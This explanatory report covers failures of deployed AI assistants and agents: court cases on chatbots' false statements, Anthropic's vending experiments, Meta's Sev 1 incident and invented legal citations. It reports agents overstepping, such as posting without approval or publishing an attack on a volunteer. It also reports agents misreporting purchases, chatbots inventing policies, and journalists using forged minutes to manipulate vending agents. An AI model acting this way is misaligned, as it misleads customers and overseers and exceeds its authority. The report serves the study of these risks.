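# How deployed AI assistants and agents fail, and how severe the failures are

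## What counts as a failure and what makes it severe

Companies have built several kinds of product around language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more text. An assistant produces output that a person reads and then acts on or ignores, such as a summary, a draft contract or an answer to a tax question. A customer-facing system is an assistant that writes to members of the public, who may reasonably take what it writes as the company's own word. An agent uses other software to take actions, over several steps, toward a goal that a person has set. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of 695 documented incidents, treats the difference between assistants and agents as a matter of degree, because the same product can consult its user at every step or report back only at the end.

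All of these systems make mistakes. The same wrong sentence may waste a minute of someone's time if a person reads it, or delete a company's customer records if it is run as a database command. So it helps to separate what went wrong, how bad the consequences were, and how often it happens.

### How text becomes an action

A language model can delete a file or send an email only through a tool call, a structured request that makes other software carry out the action. The steps below follow the loop in *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models. The customer record in them is invented.

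1. A developer gives the model a list of operations it may request. One of them is "delete record", which takes a record number.
2. An employee asks the system to clean up the duplicate entries for a customer named J. Keller.
3. The model writes a short block of structured text with the name of the operation, "delete record", and a number, 4471.
4. The company's own program reads that block and runs the deletion. Record 4471 disappears from the database.
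5. The program returns a result, "1 record deleted". The model then either requests another operation or writes a closing message to the employee.

Up to step 3, a mistake is only wrong text. The harm happens in step 4, inside ordinary database software that works as its makers intended. According to Anthropic, the model receives the developer's description of each tool and the results that come back, but not the code behind it. If the description omits that deletion is permanent, the model may have no way to detect this.

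The scope and autonomy of an AI system limit what a mistaken tool call can affect. Scope is the data, accounts and systems that the AI system can read or change. It might be one table of customer records, or the whole database if the developer carelessly gave the system a login with too much access. Autonomy is how much the system does between points of human involvement, and various schemes divide it into levels. Whoever deploys the system chooses both, which is why Wang and colleagues argue that the same model can fail differently on the same task in two companies.

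### Failure, incident and hazard

Engineers have worked on a shared vocabulary for computer failures since 1980, when two professional bodies formed a joint committee on terminology. The 2004 version, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. In this vocabulary, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. Many errors never become failures, because the system never uses the incorrect value or overwrites it in time.

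A system provides "correct service" when it serves its purpose, so a system that follows a poor specification exactly can still fail. This matters more for a chatbot than for a payroll program because nobody can write a full specification of "answer customers' questions". People may therefore disagree about whether a given answer was a failure.

A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, distinct from its cause and from the harm that follows. Wang and colleagues identify twelve modes, including "boundary violation", in which an agent does more than its user asked for. This mode covers an agent that was supposed to find cheap eggs and instead bought a dozen for about $31. It also covers a coding agent that published a post attacking a volunteer by name after he rejected its contribution to a software project. These failures caused different harms, so knowing a failure's mode is little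 help in judging its severity.

For harm itself, the most widely shared definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member states on policy. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, call an event an AI incident when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. Four groups of harm count:

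- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to a company's reputation, so a chatbot that only loses its owner money has caused an incident. An AI hazard is an event, such as a near miss, that could plausibly lead to one of these harms. A *serious* incident involves a death, serious damage to health or property, a serious violation of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means.

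Other frameworks define incidents differently. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes near harm as well as harm. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, count a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power therefore qualifies, but one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't. A chatbot's wrong answer normally isn't an incident either if nobody relies on it. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, a framework from Georgetown University, put near misses in a class of "harm issues", separate from "harm events". Suppose a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who is using a cloned voice. If no other harm followed, the case is an incident for the database,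 a hazard for the OECD and a harm issue under the Georgetown framework, so the number of "incidents" reported depends heavily on the definition used.

### Frequency, severity and the average

Severity is how bad the consequences of one failure are. Frequency is how often the failure happens. The usual way to combine them is the expected loss, a sum over all failure modes:

expected loss per task = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₙ × Lₙ

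Here p is the probability that a task ends in that failure mode, and L is the loss when it does. Multiplying pL by the number of tasks a day gives the average daily loss.

Take an invented support system that handles 10,000 tasks a day and has two failure modes.

| Failure mode | Chance per task | Loss each time | Average loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 1 in 100 | $40 | $4,000 |
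| Deletion of company data | 1 in 10 million | $5 million | $5,000 |

By this measure the two failures are similar, with the deletion slightly worse, but they are very different for the firm that runs the system. There are about 100 wrong answers a day, and on roughly nineteen days in twenty they cost between $3,200 and $4,800 in total. The firm can budget for that or pay someone to improve the answers. The deletion happens on average one day in 1,000 and costs $5 million when it does.

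If every task carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one deletion within a year is about 31%. Suppose the firm has $2 million in reserve. It will most likely lose nothing this year, but a deletion would bankrupt it, leaving no later days over which the loss could average out to $5,000 a day. A company running a thousand such systems, or an insurer covering a thousand such firms, would see losses close to that average.

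Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They proposed listing every scenario with its probability and consequence, then plotting the chance of exceeding each size of loss. The expected loss is only the mean of that curve. They also added a category to the list for scenarios nobody had thought of. That category may deserve a lot of weight for an agent with wide scope.

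It is also unclear where the "1 in 10 million" in the second row of the table could come from, since the firm can count its wrong answers but has no deletions to count. Even after a full year without a deletion, or 3.65 million tasks, a standard 95% confidence bound allows a rate of about 8 in 10 million, which would put the expected loss at about $41,000 a day. Kaplan and Garrick reserve the word "frequency" for what repeated trials can measure and use "probability" for a degree of belief. The deletion figure is a degree of belief, and the whole comparison depends on it.

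### What severity depends on

Even the $5 million is shorthand. Numerical scales compress severity into a single grade, but several separate facts lie behind any such grade.

The simplest of them is how many people the failure reaches. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, under which banks and other financial firms report computer failures, offers a detailed precedent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) summarises its thresholds, which include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of over 24 hours, and a financial impact above €100,000. Firms must also add together related failures that share a root cause. Gomez and colleagues found no such provision in the AI incident rules they examined, which assess events one at a time. That seems a real gap, since an AI system with a wrong refund rule will tend to repeat it to every customer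 who asks. The $40 errors in the example add up to about $1.5 million a year.

Severity also depends on what is lost. Avižienis and colleagues measure an outage by its length, a safety failure by the danger to life, a leak by the type of information, and data corruption by the extent of the damage and the chance of recovery. They also compare the harm with the benefit of the service when it works. A failure is minor if the two are similar in size, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater. If a correct support answer is worth $10 to the firm, a $40 mistake is fairly minor, while the deletion costs 500,000 times the benefit. Hoffmann and Frase separate tangible harm, which a third party can observe and verify, from intangible harm such as distress or lost trust, where reasonable people may disagree about whether it occurred. Dollar estimates tend to leave out intangible harm.

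Whether a failure's effect can be undone is separate from how large it is. Gomez and colleagues assess reversibility in four layers: containing the failure, regaining control, restoring the technical state, and restoring the state of society. Recovery can succeed in one layer and fail in another. For example, a hospital may recover its appointment database in an afternoon, but that does not help a patient who has already missed an operation. Wang and colleagues add that an action can be undone only if it leaves intact whatever is needed to undo it, so reversibility depends largely on which operations the deployer allowed.

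An error can become more severe the longer it goes unnoticed, because more people rely on it and old backups expire. Avižienis and colleagues call an unnoticed error latent. A crash is obvious at once, whereas a fluent wrong answer looks just like a right one, so the detection delay (the time between an error and its discovery) can be long even when the error is simple. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including severity, the number of people affected, the breadth of deployment and the system's autonomy. It has a field for the date of first known occurrence but none for the date of discovery, so the detection delay is easily lost from the record. It also has no field for reversibility, although the OECD's 2024 paper included it among the dimensions of harm.

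Finally, it matters whether the person harmed had any say in the use of the system. Article 7(2) of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets out criteria for deciding which further uses of AI to class as high-risk. They include how many people are affected, whether the outcome can be reversed, whether people can reasonably opt out, and whether they are in a weak position relative to the organisation using the system. With agents, the person harmed may not know that a system was involved. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while testing what it could do in a booking system, removed someone with no connection to the agent or its user from a waiting list and then could not restore the place.

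### One wrong conclusion in four settings

Suppose the company in the J. Keller example has two customers of that name at one address, a father and a son. A model compares their entries and wrongly concludes that one is a duplicate. This is an easy mistake to make, and Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that similar names do not establish identity and that nobody can reverse a merger through the database's ordinary interface.

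In the mildest case, an analyst reads the sentence in a summary and opens both entries. She sees that the dates of birth are thirty years apart and moves on, having lost two minutes to the mistake.

Suppose the son asks the company's chatbot about a renewal notice for his insurance, and it tells him the same thing, that his account is a duplicate and he can ignore the notice. He cannot see the other record and has no reason to doubt the company, so he lets his cover lapse. The company can reinstate the policy if he finds out next week, but the mistake will be much harder to fix if he finds out when he makes a claim.

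Inside the company, a clerk receives the same sentence from an assistant and merges the two records. The clerk could have checked the dates of birth but didn't, on what was the fortieth merger of the afternoon. The mistake is now in the database, where the billing and claims departments treat it as fact, so the failure of one system has become a fault in the next. The son took part in none of the conversations. His record could be restored from a backup for as long as the company keeps one.

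A company asks an agent with permission to delete records to clean up its whole customer table overnight. The agent applies the same reasoning to 3,000 pairs of similar entries and requests a deletion for each. If it is wrong about 2% of them, 60 people have lost their records by morning, and no employee has seen the agent's claim that any record was a duplicate. The agent then reports that it removed 3,000 duplicates, which is the result the company hoped for. The first complaint arrives six weeks later, when the deleted records are no longer in the backups, which go back only thirty days.

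## Wrong statements and concessions to customers

Most customers, like the son in the insurance example, cannot check what a company's chatbot tells them, so a wrong answer can easily lead to a loss. A customer asks a question, and the system describes a policy or makes a promise, either on the company's website or in an email with the company's name on it. The customer relies on the answer and spends money or lets a deadline pass. Later the company's staff apply the real policy, and either the customer or the company bears the loss.

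### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), involved less than a thousand dollars. The facts below come from the decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, Air Canada did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page that stated the rule correctly.

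Moffatt bought a flight to Toronto and then one back, for C$1,630.36 in total, and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Air Canada refused it. Moffatt later sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. In February 2023, 89 days after the chat, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

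Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to prove a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The correct page did not help Air Canada, because customers had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

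The decision has limited value as a precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal and Air Canada defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms without filing a copy of them. Air Canada also gave no information about how its chatbot worked, so the case does not establish that a language model made up the rule.

### Courts and regulators since 2024

A German court reached a similar result through different reasoning in May 2026. Two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company. Neither has completed specialist training. In April 2025 the company's chatbot said yes when asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Asked further questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist in Germany. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.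 The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and has published the judgment.

Aesthetify said that an outside firm had built the chatbot and had trained it only on the company's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claim about the two men. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the chatbot's answers were still the company's own commercial conduct, because the company had deployed the chatbot and could control it. As evidence of control, the judges noted that after the association's warning letter, the company had the chatbot reprogrammed to answer such questions neutrally and added a filter for the German word for "specialist". They reasoned that since the fix was so easy, the company could have made it before launch.

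The company also argued that customers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them. The judges knew of no basis for this claim. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the company would probably not have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted it.

The association in the Hamm case did not have to prove a loss, because it sought an injunction rather than damages. Aesthetify had to pay €260 in warning costs plus interest, and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The court did not decide whether a company is also liable for false statements that a user provokes with leading questions. The judgment may be overturned, since CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed it as not final in June, with leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

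*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a comparison of the two cases by the law firm DLA Piper, suggests that courts may be moving towards strict liability, in which a company is liable for a false statement even if it took care. That reads a little too much into *Moffatt*, since Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. The two decisions do share a refusal to treat a chatbot as a third party. DLA Piper found no similar ruling in the United States as of June 2026. However, California's AB 316, a statute enacted in 2025, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

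Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, takes the same view as the court in Hamm. Its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent just as they are for an employee, even if another firm supplied the agent. Businesses that breach consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

In June 2026 a Munich court extended the idea to a search engine when it held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users could check those sources, but the court called the summaries "the defendant's own statements". The publishers had not asked the system anything, so they could not have protected themselves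 by doubting its answer.

The clearest departure is a Chinese case in which the user lost. In June 2025, a man named Liang used a general-purpose AI app to look up a university, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, the app's replies maintained that the information was correct. According to Li (2026), they also promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and advised him to sue. He sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in January 2026 in a judgment that is now final. Sixth Tone reports that the court classed AI-generated content as a service, not a product, so a user must prove that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. According to a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG, the promise of money had no effect because an AI system is not a legal subject and cannot act as its provider's agent or representative,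 so its promises do not express the provider's intent.

The Hangzhou case and *Moffatt* differ less than they seem to, since both required the claimant to prove carelessness and a loss. Moffatt could do so with two tickets and a screenshot. Liang was asking an app about a university that the app's company didn't run, and few people would mistake the app's bet for company policy. People are much more likely to believe a chatbot that describes its own company's refund rules, and it is unclear whether the Hangzhou court would excuse an airline that used one.

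### One invented rule and many customers

Most such mistakes never reach a court. In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, "Sam" replied that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature. No such policy existed, and the email did not disclose that "Sam" was an AI system.

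Programmers often work on several machines, so the rule would have made the product much less useful to them. The exchange spread on Reddit and Hacker News, where customers wrote that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied there that the company had no such rule and that a recent change to login security might have caused the problem. He apologised, refunded the customer and said that Cursor would now label AI replies in its support emails. The posts are the only evidence of the cancellations, so their number and cost are unknown outside the company.

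PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*, an article in the payments trade press, calls this kind of error a confabulation, meaning that the system lacks the answer and produces a plausible one instead. In Cursor's case, the made-up answer also obscured a software fault, which the customer had in effect reported and the reply explained away. A company learns about many of its faults through customer support, so a system that invents reasons for them can delay the detection of problems it did not cause.

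How much a wrong rule costs depends mainly on how many people hear it before someone corrects it. Suppose an airline's chatbot gives Moffatt's answer to everyone who asks. All the figures here are invented except the loss per customer and the 89 days, which come from the case. If 20 customers a day ask and one in four relies on the answer, then

total loss = 20 × ¼ × C$650.88 × 89 days ≈ C$290,000

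spread over 445 customers. Now suppose that 50 clerks answer the same questions and one of them has misunderstood the rule. That clerk would mislead about nine customers, at a cost of around C$5,800, and some of them would hear the correct rule from a colleague in time. The comparison favours the clerks less if the mistake is in their training manual, because then all 50 repeat it.

The company may bear very little of this loss. If one customer in a hundred pursues a claim as far as Moffatt did, the airline pays about C$3,000 and its customers bear the rest. Legal costs are therefore a poor measure of severity and give a company little reason to look for the error. In its guidance, the CMA asks businesses to act especially quickly when an agent deals with many people or vulnerable customers.

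### Systems that can grant what they promise

Air Canada's chatbot could describe refunds but not pay them. Companies now also let such systems issue discount codes, change prices or give refunds, so a persuasive customer can get the system to grant a concession.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a British shop whose chatbot gave a customer a code for 80% off. The shop cancelled the order and returned the deposit. The story rests on a social media post, but it raises a real legal question. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by what its agent agreed if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to believe that the agent could agree to it. A branded chat window used for official customer service may well create that belief. A customer who had spent an hour persuading the chatbot to give an 80% discount would find it harder to claim that belief.

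The shop could still cancel because no goods had left the building. The most detailed account of what happens without that safeguard comes from a small vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems, let an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the business, which consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

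Claudius made both kinds of error. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that it had made up. Employees talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let others reduce their prices afterwards based on those codes. It gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When an employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. The business lost money. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests.

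In November 2025 Anthropic installed a vending machine run by Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Joanna Stern described the result in an article that To Vima republished. The first version of Claudius refused improper requests while only a few people had access, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, until it announced a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and all prices dropped to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. The business was soon more than $1,000 in debt, although the newsroom returned the PlayStation.

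Anthropic then supplied a version with a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, and a second agent called Seymour Cash to act as chief executive. The new version resisted the journalists for a while. One of them responded with forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the minutes to Cash, Cash accepted them after the two agents discussed them, and everything was free again. Anthropic and Andon Labs thought the accumulated conversation might have crowded out the original instructions. The model also had fewer safeguards than the models Anthropic offers to the public.

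The same changes worked better in Anthropic's own offices. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase. After Cash's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up the whole price, while a discount gave up only part of it. Counting only discounts would therefore have shown a large improvement even though much of the generosity had moved to refunds and store credits. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, and Anthropic concluded that the business may have become profitable in spite of Cash, its chief executive.

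Fixed procedures seem to have helped more. Claudius now had to research cost and delivery time before quoting a price, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect payment before placing an order. It also couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person saw every purchase first. It is hard to say how much each measure contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same months, and its employees were growing tired of haggling.

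By mid-2026, a later agent from Andon Labs was harder to fool. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists asked an agent called Vendo to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery that named senior staff. But while handling dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of orders and recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time.

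### Error rates and the case for deployment

These episodes don't show how often the agents fail with ordinary customers, because Anthropic's staff and the journalists were often trying to make them fail. The closest figure to a failure rate in the vending experiments is the share of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers that Seymour Cash approved. It refused more than a hundred and approved about eight times as many, or roughly eight in nine, though some of the approvals may have been justified.

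Simulated customers allow a cleaner measurement. *τ²-Bench* (Barres et al., 2025) gives an agent a written company policy and a set of tools, and has another language model play the customer. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's records as they should be. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Sonnet 4.5, the model behind the later Claudius, completed about 86% of the retail tasks, 70% of the airline tasks and 98% of the telecom tasks.

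Current models are stronger, so these scores probably overstate today's error rates on the same tasks. The failures include unfinished work as well as breaches of policy, and each score is an average, so it doesn't show whether an agent would succeed every time on the same request. A 30% failure rate on airline tasks is also difficult to judge because no human agents took the test, so we don't know how call-centre employees would do with the same policy and customers.

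Companies sometimes publish figures that compare their AI assistants with human agents. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human agents, resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of eleven, and came back with the same problem 25% less often. Those are large benefits for customers as well as for Klarna, and they are much of the reason companies accept the risk that an assistant will occasionally invent a policy.

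But neither satisfaction nor repeat contact measures whether the answers were correct. Moffatt would probably have counted as a satisfied customer until Air Canada refused the refund. To find the error rate, a company would have to check a sample of answers from both its AI system and its employees against its policy. The CMA recommends that businesses regularly review an AI agent's exchanges with customers, but does not ask them to publish the results.

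Some companies have partly reversed their shift from staff to AI. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again while keeping the assistant. A few months later the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 redundancies it had announced after introducing a voice bot. The bank had said the bot reduced the number of calls, but the employees' union said calls were rising and managers were answering phones.

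## Wrong advice to employees and professionals

Employees and professionals can catch a wrong answer more easily than customers can, because they usually know the subject and can look things up. But they can also do more damage by acting on one. In the J. Keller example, the assistant could not merge the two records, but the clerk who read its answer could. An assistant without access to any system can therefore still cause serious harm if the person it advises has access and acts without checking.

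Sometimes nobody checks a language model's answer because each person relies on someone else to do it. The answer is fluent and well organised, which people take as signs of care in a colleague's work. The person who asked for it may pass it on as a rough draft, while the recipient assumes the sender has read it closely.

### Meta's Sev 1 incident

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, a technology news site that saw internal messages and an incident report. Another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that for nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could reach systems that held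 sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident Sev 1, the second-highest level on its scale.

Accounts differ on whether the agent exposed the data itself. The Information's article opens by attributing the exposure to an action the agent took without approval, and the OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-written entry in its incident monitor, gives the same impression. But Meta told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*. The two versions are compatible, because the agent published the post without approval and a person then took the action that exposed the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) also describes the event this way. The post still mattered because it took away the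 engineer's chance to read the answer before anyone else could act on it.

Meta also said that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer on the post and the employee's own reply in the thread. The spokesperson added that nothing would have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had "known better, or did other checks". In effect, Meta argued that a human colleague could also have given bad advice.

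That is true, but it doesn't tell us whether the agent made such an incident more likely. To find out, Meta would need to compare how often agents and employees give wrong answers on the same forum, and how often people act on each group's answers without checking further. It could also post identical wrong answers under a colleague's name and under a bot's in a copy of its systems, and count how many engineers follow each. The comparison should include questions that human experts leave unanswered, because a colleague who doesn't know the answer will often say nothing, whereas an agent can answer every question within minutes.

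The incident is some evidence against two common safeguards. A label on AI-written text did not prevent it, and limits on the agent's own access would not have either. Nik Kairinos, the head of an AI safety company, said in ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output".

### The Deloitte report

Meta's employee at least knew that an AI had written the advice. When a firm puts AI-written text into a finished document under its own name, readers usually don't know that an AI wrote it.

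In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The final report is dated 4 July 2025. Seven weeks later a journalist contacted the department with a list of errors that a welfare academic had noticed in the report.

The correspondence, which DEWR (2025) released under freedom of information law, describes several errors in the report. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford on six pages, and she confirmed that neither existed. It gave a false title for a real article by Terry Carney and used the article to justify a software design principle, although the article criticised excessive conditions on welfare payments. It also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, as Paoli (2025)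 reported in Fortune.

The department had agreed to the use of AI tools only to analyse computer code. Deloitte told the finance ministry in September that it had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department objected that Deloitte had told it only about badly transcribed references and had never mentioned AI as the cause. It demanded back the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte repaid over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

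Deloitte maintains that the corrections changed none of its findings, and the department has said that the substance of the review stands. They may well be right, since a claim can be true even if its footnote is false. However, the department had paid for independent assurance that a system affecting people's welfare payments worked as intended, and the findings were cleared by Deloitte's own internal check, under its chief risk officer. An outsider who knew the literature found the errors in the first version after both Deloitte and the department had missed them.

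### Invented citations in court

Courts keep a better record of such errors than consulting firms do, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations and judges write down what they find. Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains a database of decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The total rose from 712 at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), to 2,334 on 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

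The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, but some of the decline may be due to a delay in finding cases. If the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. That is over 200 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow too.

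Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers. Lawyers received a professional sanction in 116 cases. An overlapping group of 158 cases led to a penalty or fee award of more than a dollar. The median was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their filing.

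A client can lose a claim because their lawyer filed false AI citations, without ever seeing the brief. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* covers a New York lawsuit that ended when the judge imposed sanctions. The judge later ordered the attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

In the most serious entries, an invented case made it into an official decision. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. State*, where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as users of AI. A month earlier, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on authorities that did not exist.

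These cases are rare compared with all litigation, and Charlotin himself doubts that there are many, "all things considered". *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* (2026), by the legal software company Clio, counts about 955 among roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023, or around one in 42,000. But this ratio is weak evidence of how often AI-assisted filings are wrong, because the 40 million include a great many cases in which nobody used AI, and the 955 include only errors that a judge noticed and wrote about.

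These errors are also getting harder to detect. A federal appeals court observed in February 2026 that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Anyone can find out that a case doesn't exist by searching for its name, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support the argument.

### How often people catch wrong advice

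Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Meta's incident was an error of commission.

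Wrong advice can mislead specialists even on a task they do every day. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Part of each gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong on 30% of images.

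*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares performance under misleading advice with a baseline for the same kind of question. Accuracy fell from 51% to 34% in an art task for non-experts, and from 51% to 44% in a dermatology task for professionals. The professionals kept their own correct judgement about 85% of the time when the AI was wrong, but switched to the AI's answer only about 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. They may have resisted bad advice partly because they were reluctant to take any advice.

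The largest of these projects tested whether people admit not knowing an answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, 44% of answers were "I don't know" when people worked alone and 3% when they could ask the AI. In another, participants were right 28% of the time without the AI and 10% with access to it, but their average confidence was 30 without it and 76 with it.

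When participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, they consulted the AI less, and accuracy with AI access rose from 10% to 17%. That was still about half the accuracy of people who answered without AI under the same incentives. Film trivia for ten cents a question differs greatly from professional work, and stronger models answered most of these questions correctly, so the experiments don't estimate how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use. But they weaken Meta's comparison with a human adviser, because someone with an AI system at hand seems much less likely to stay silent about things they don't know.

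*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, provides some evidence to the contrary. It compared notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not, and a statistical classifier could barely tell them apart. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but it doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong statement, which the mammogram study tested directly.

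### When review helps

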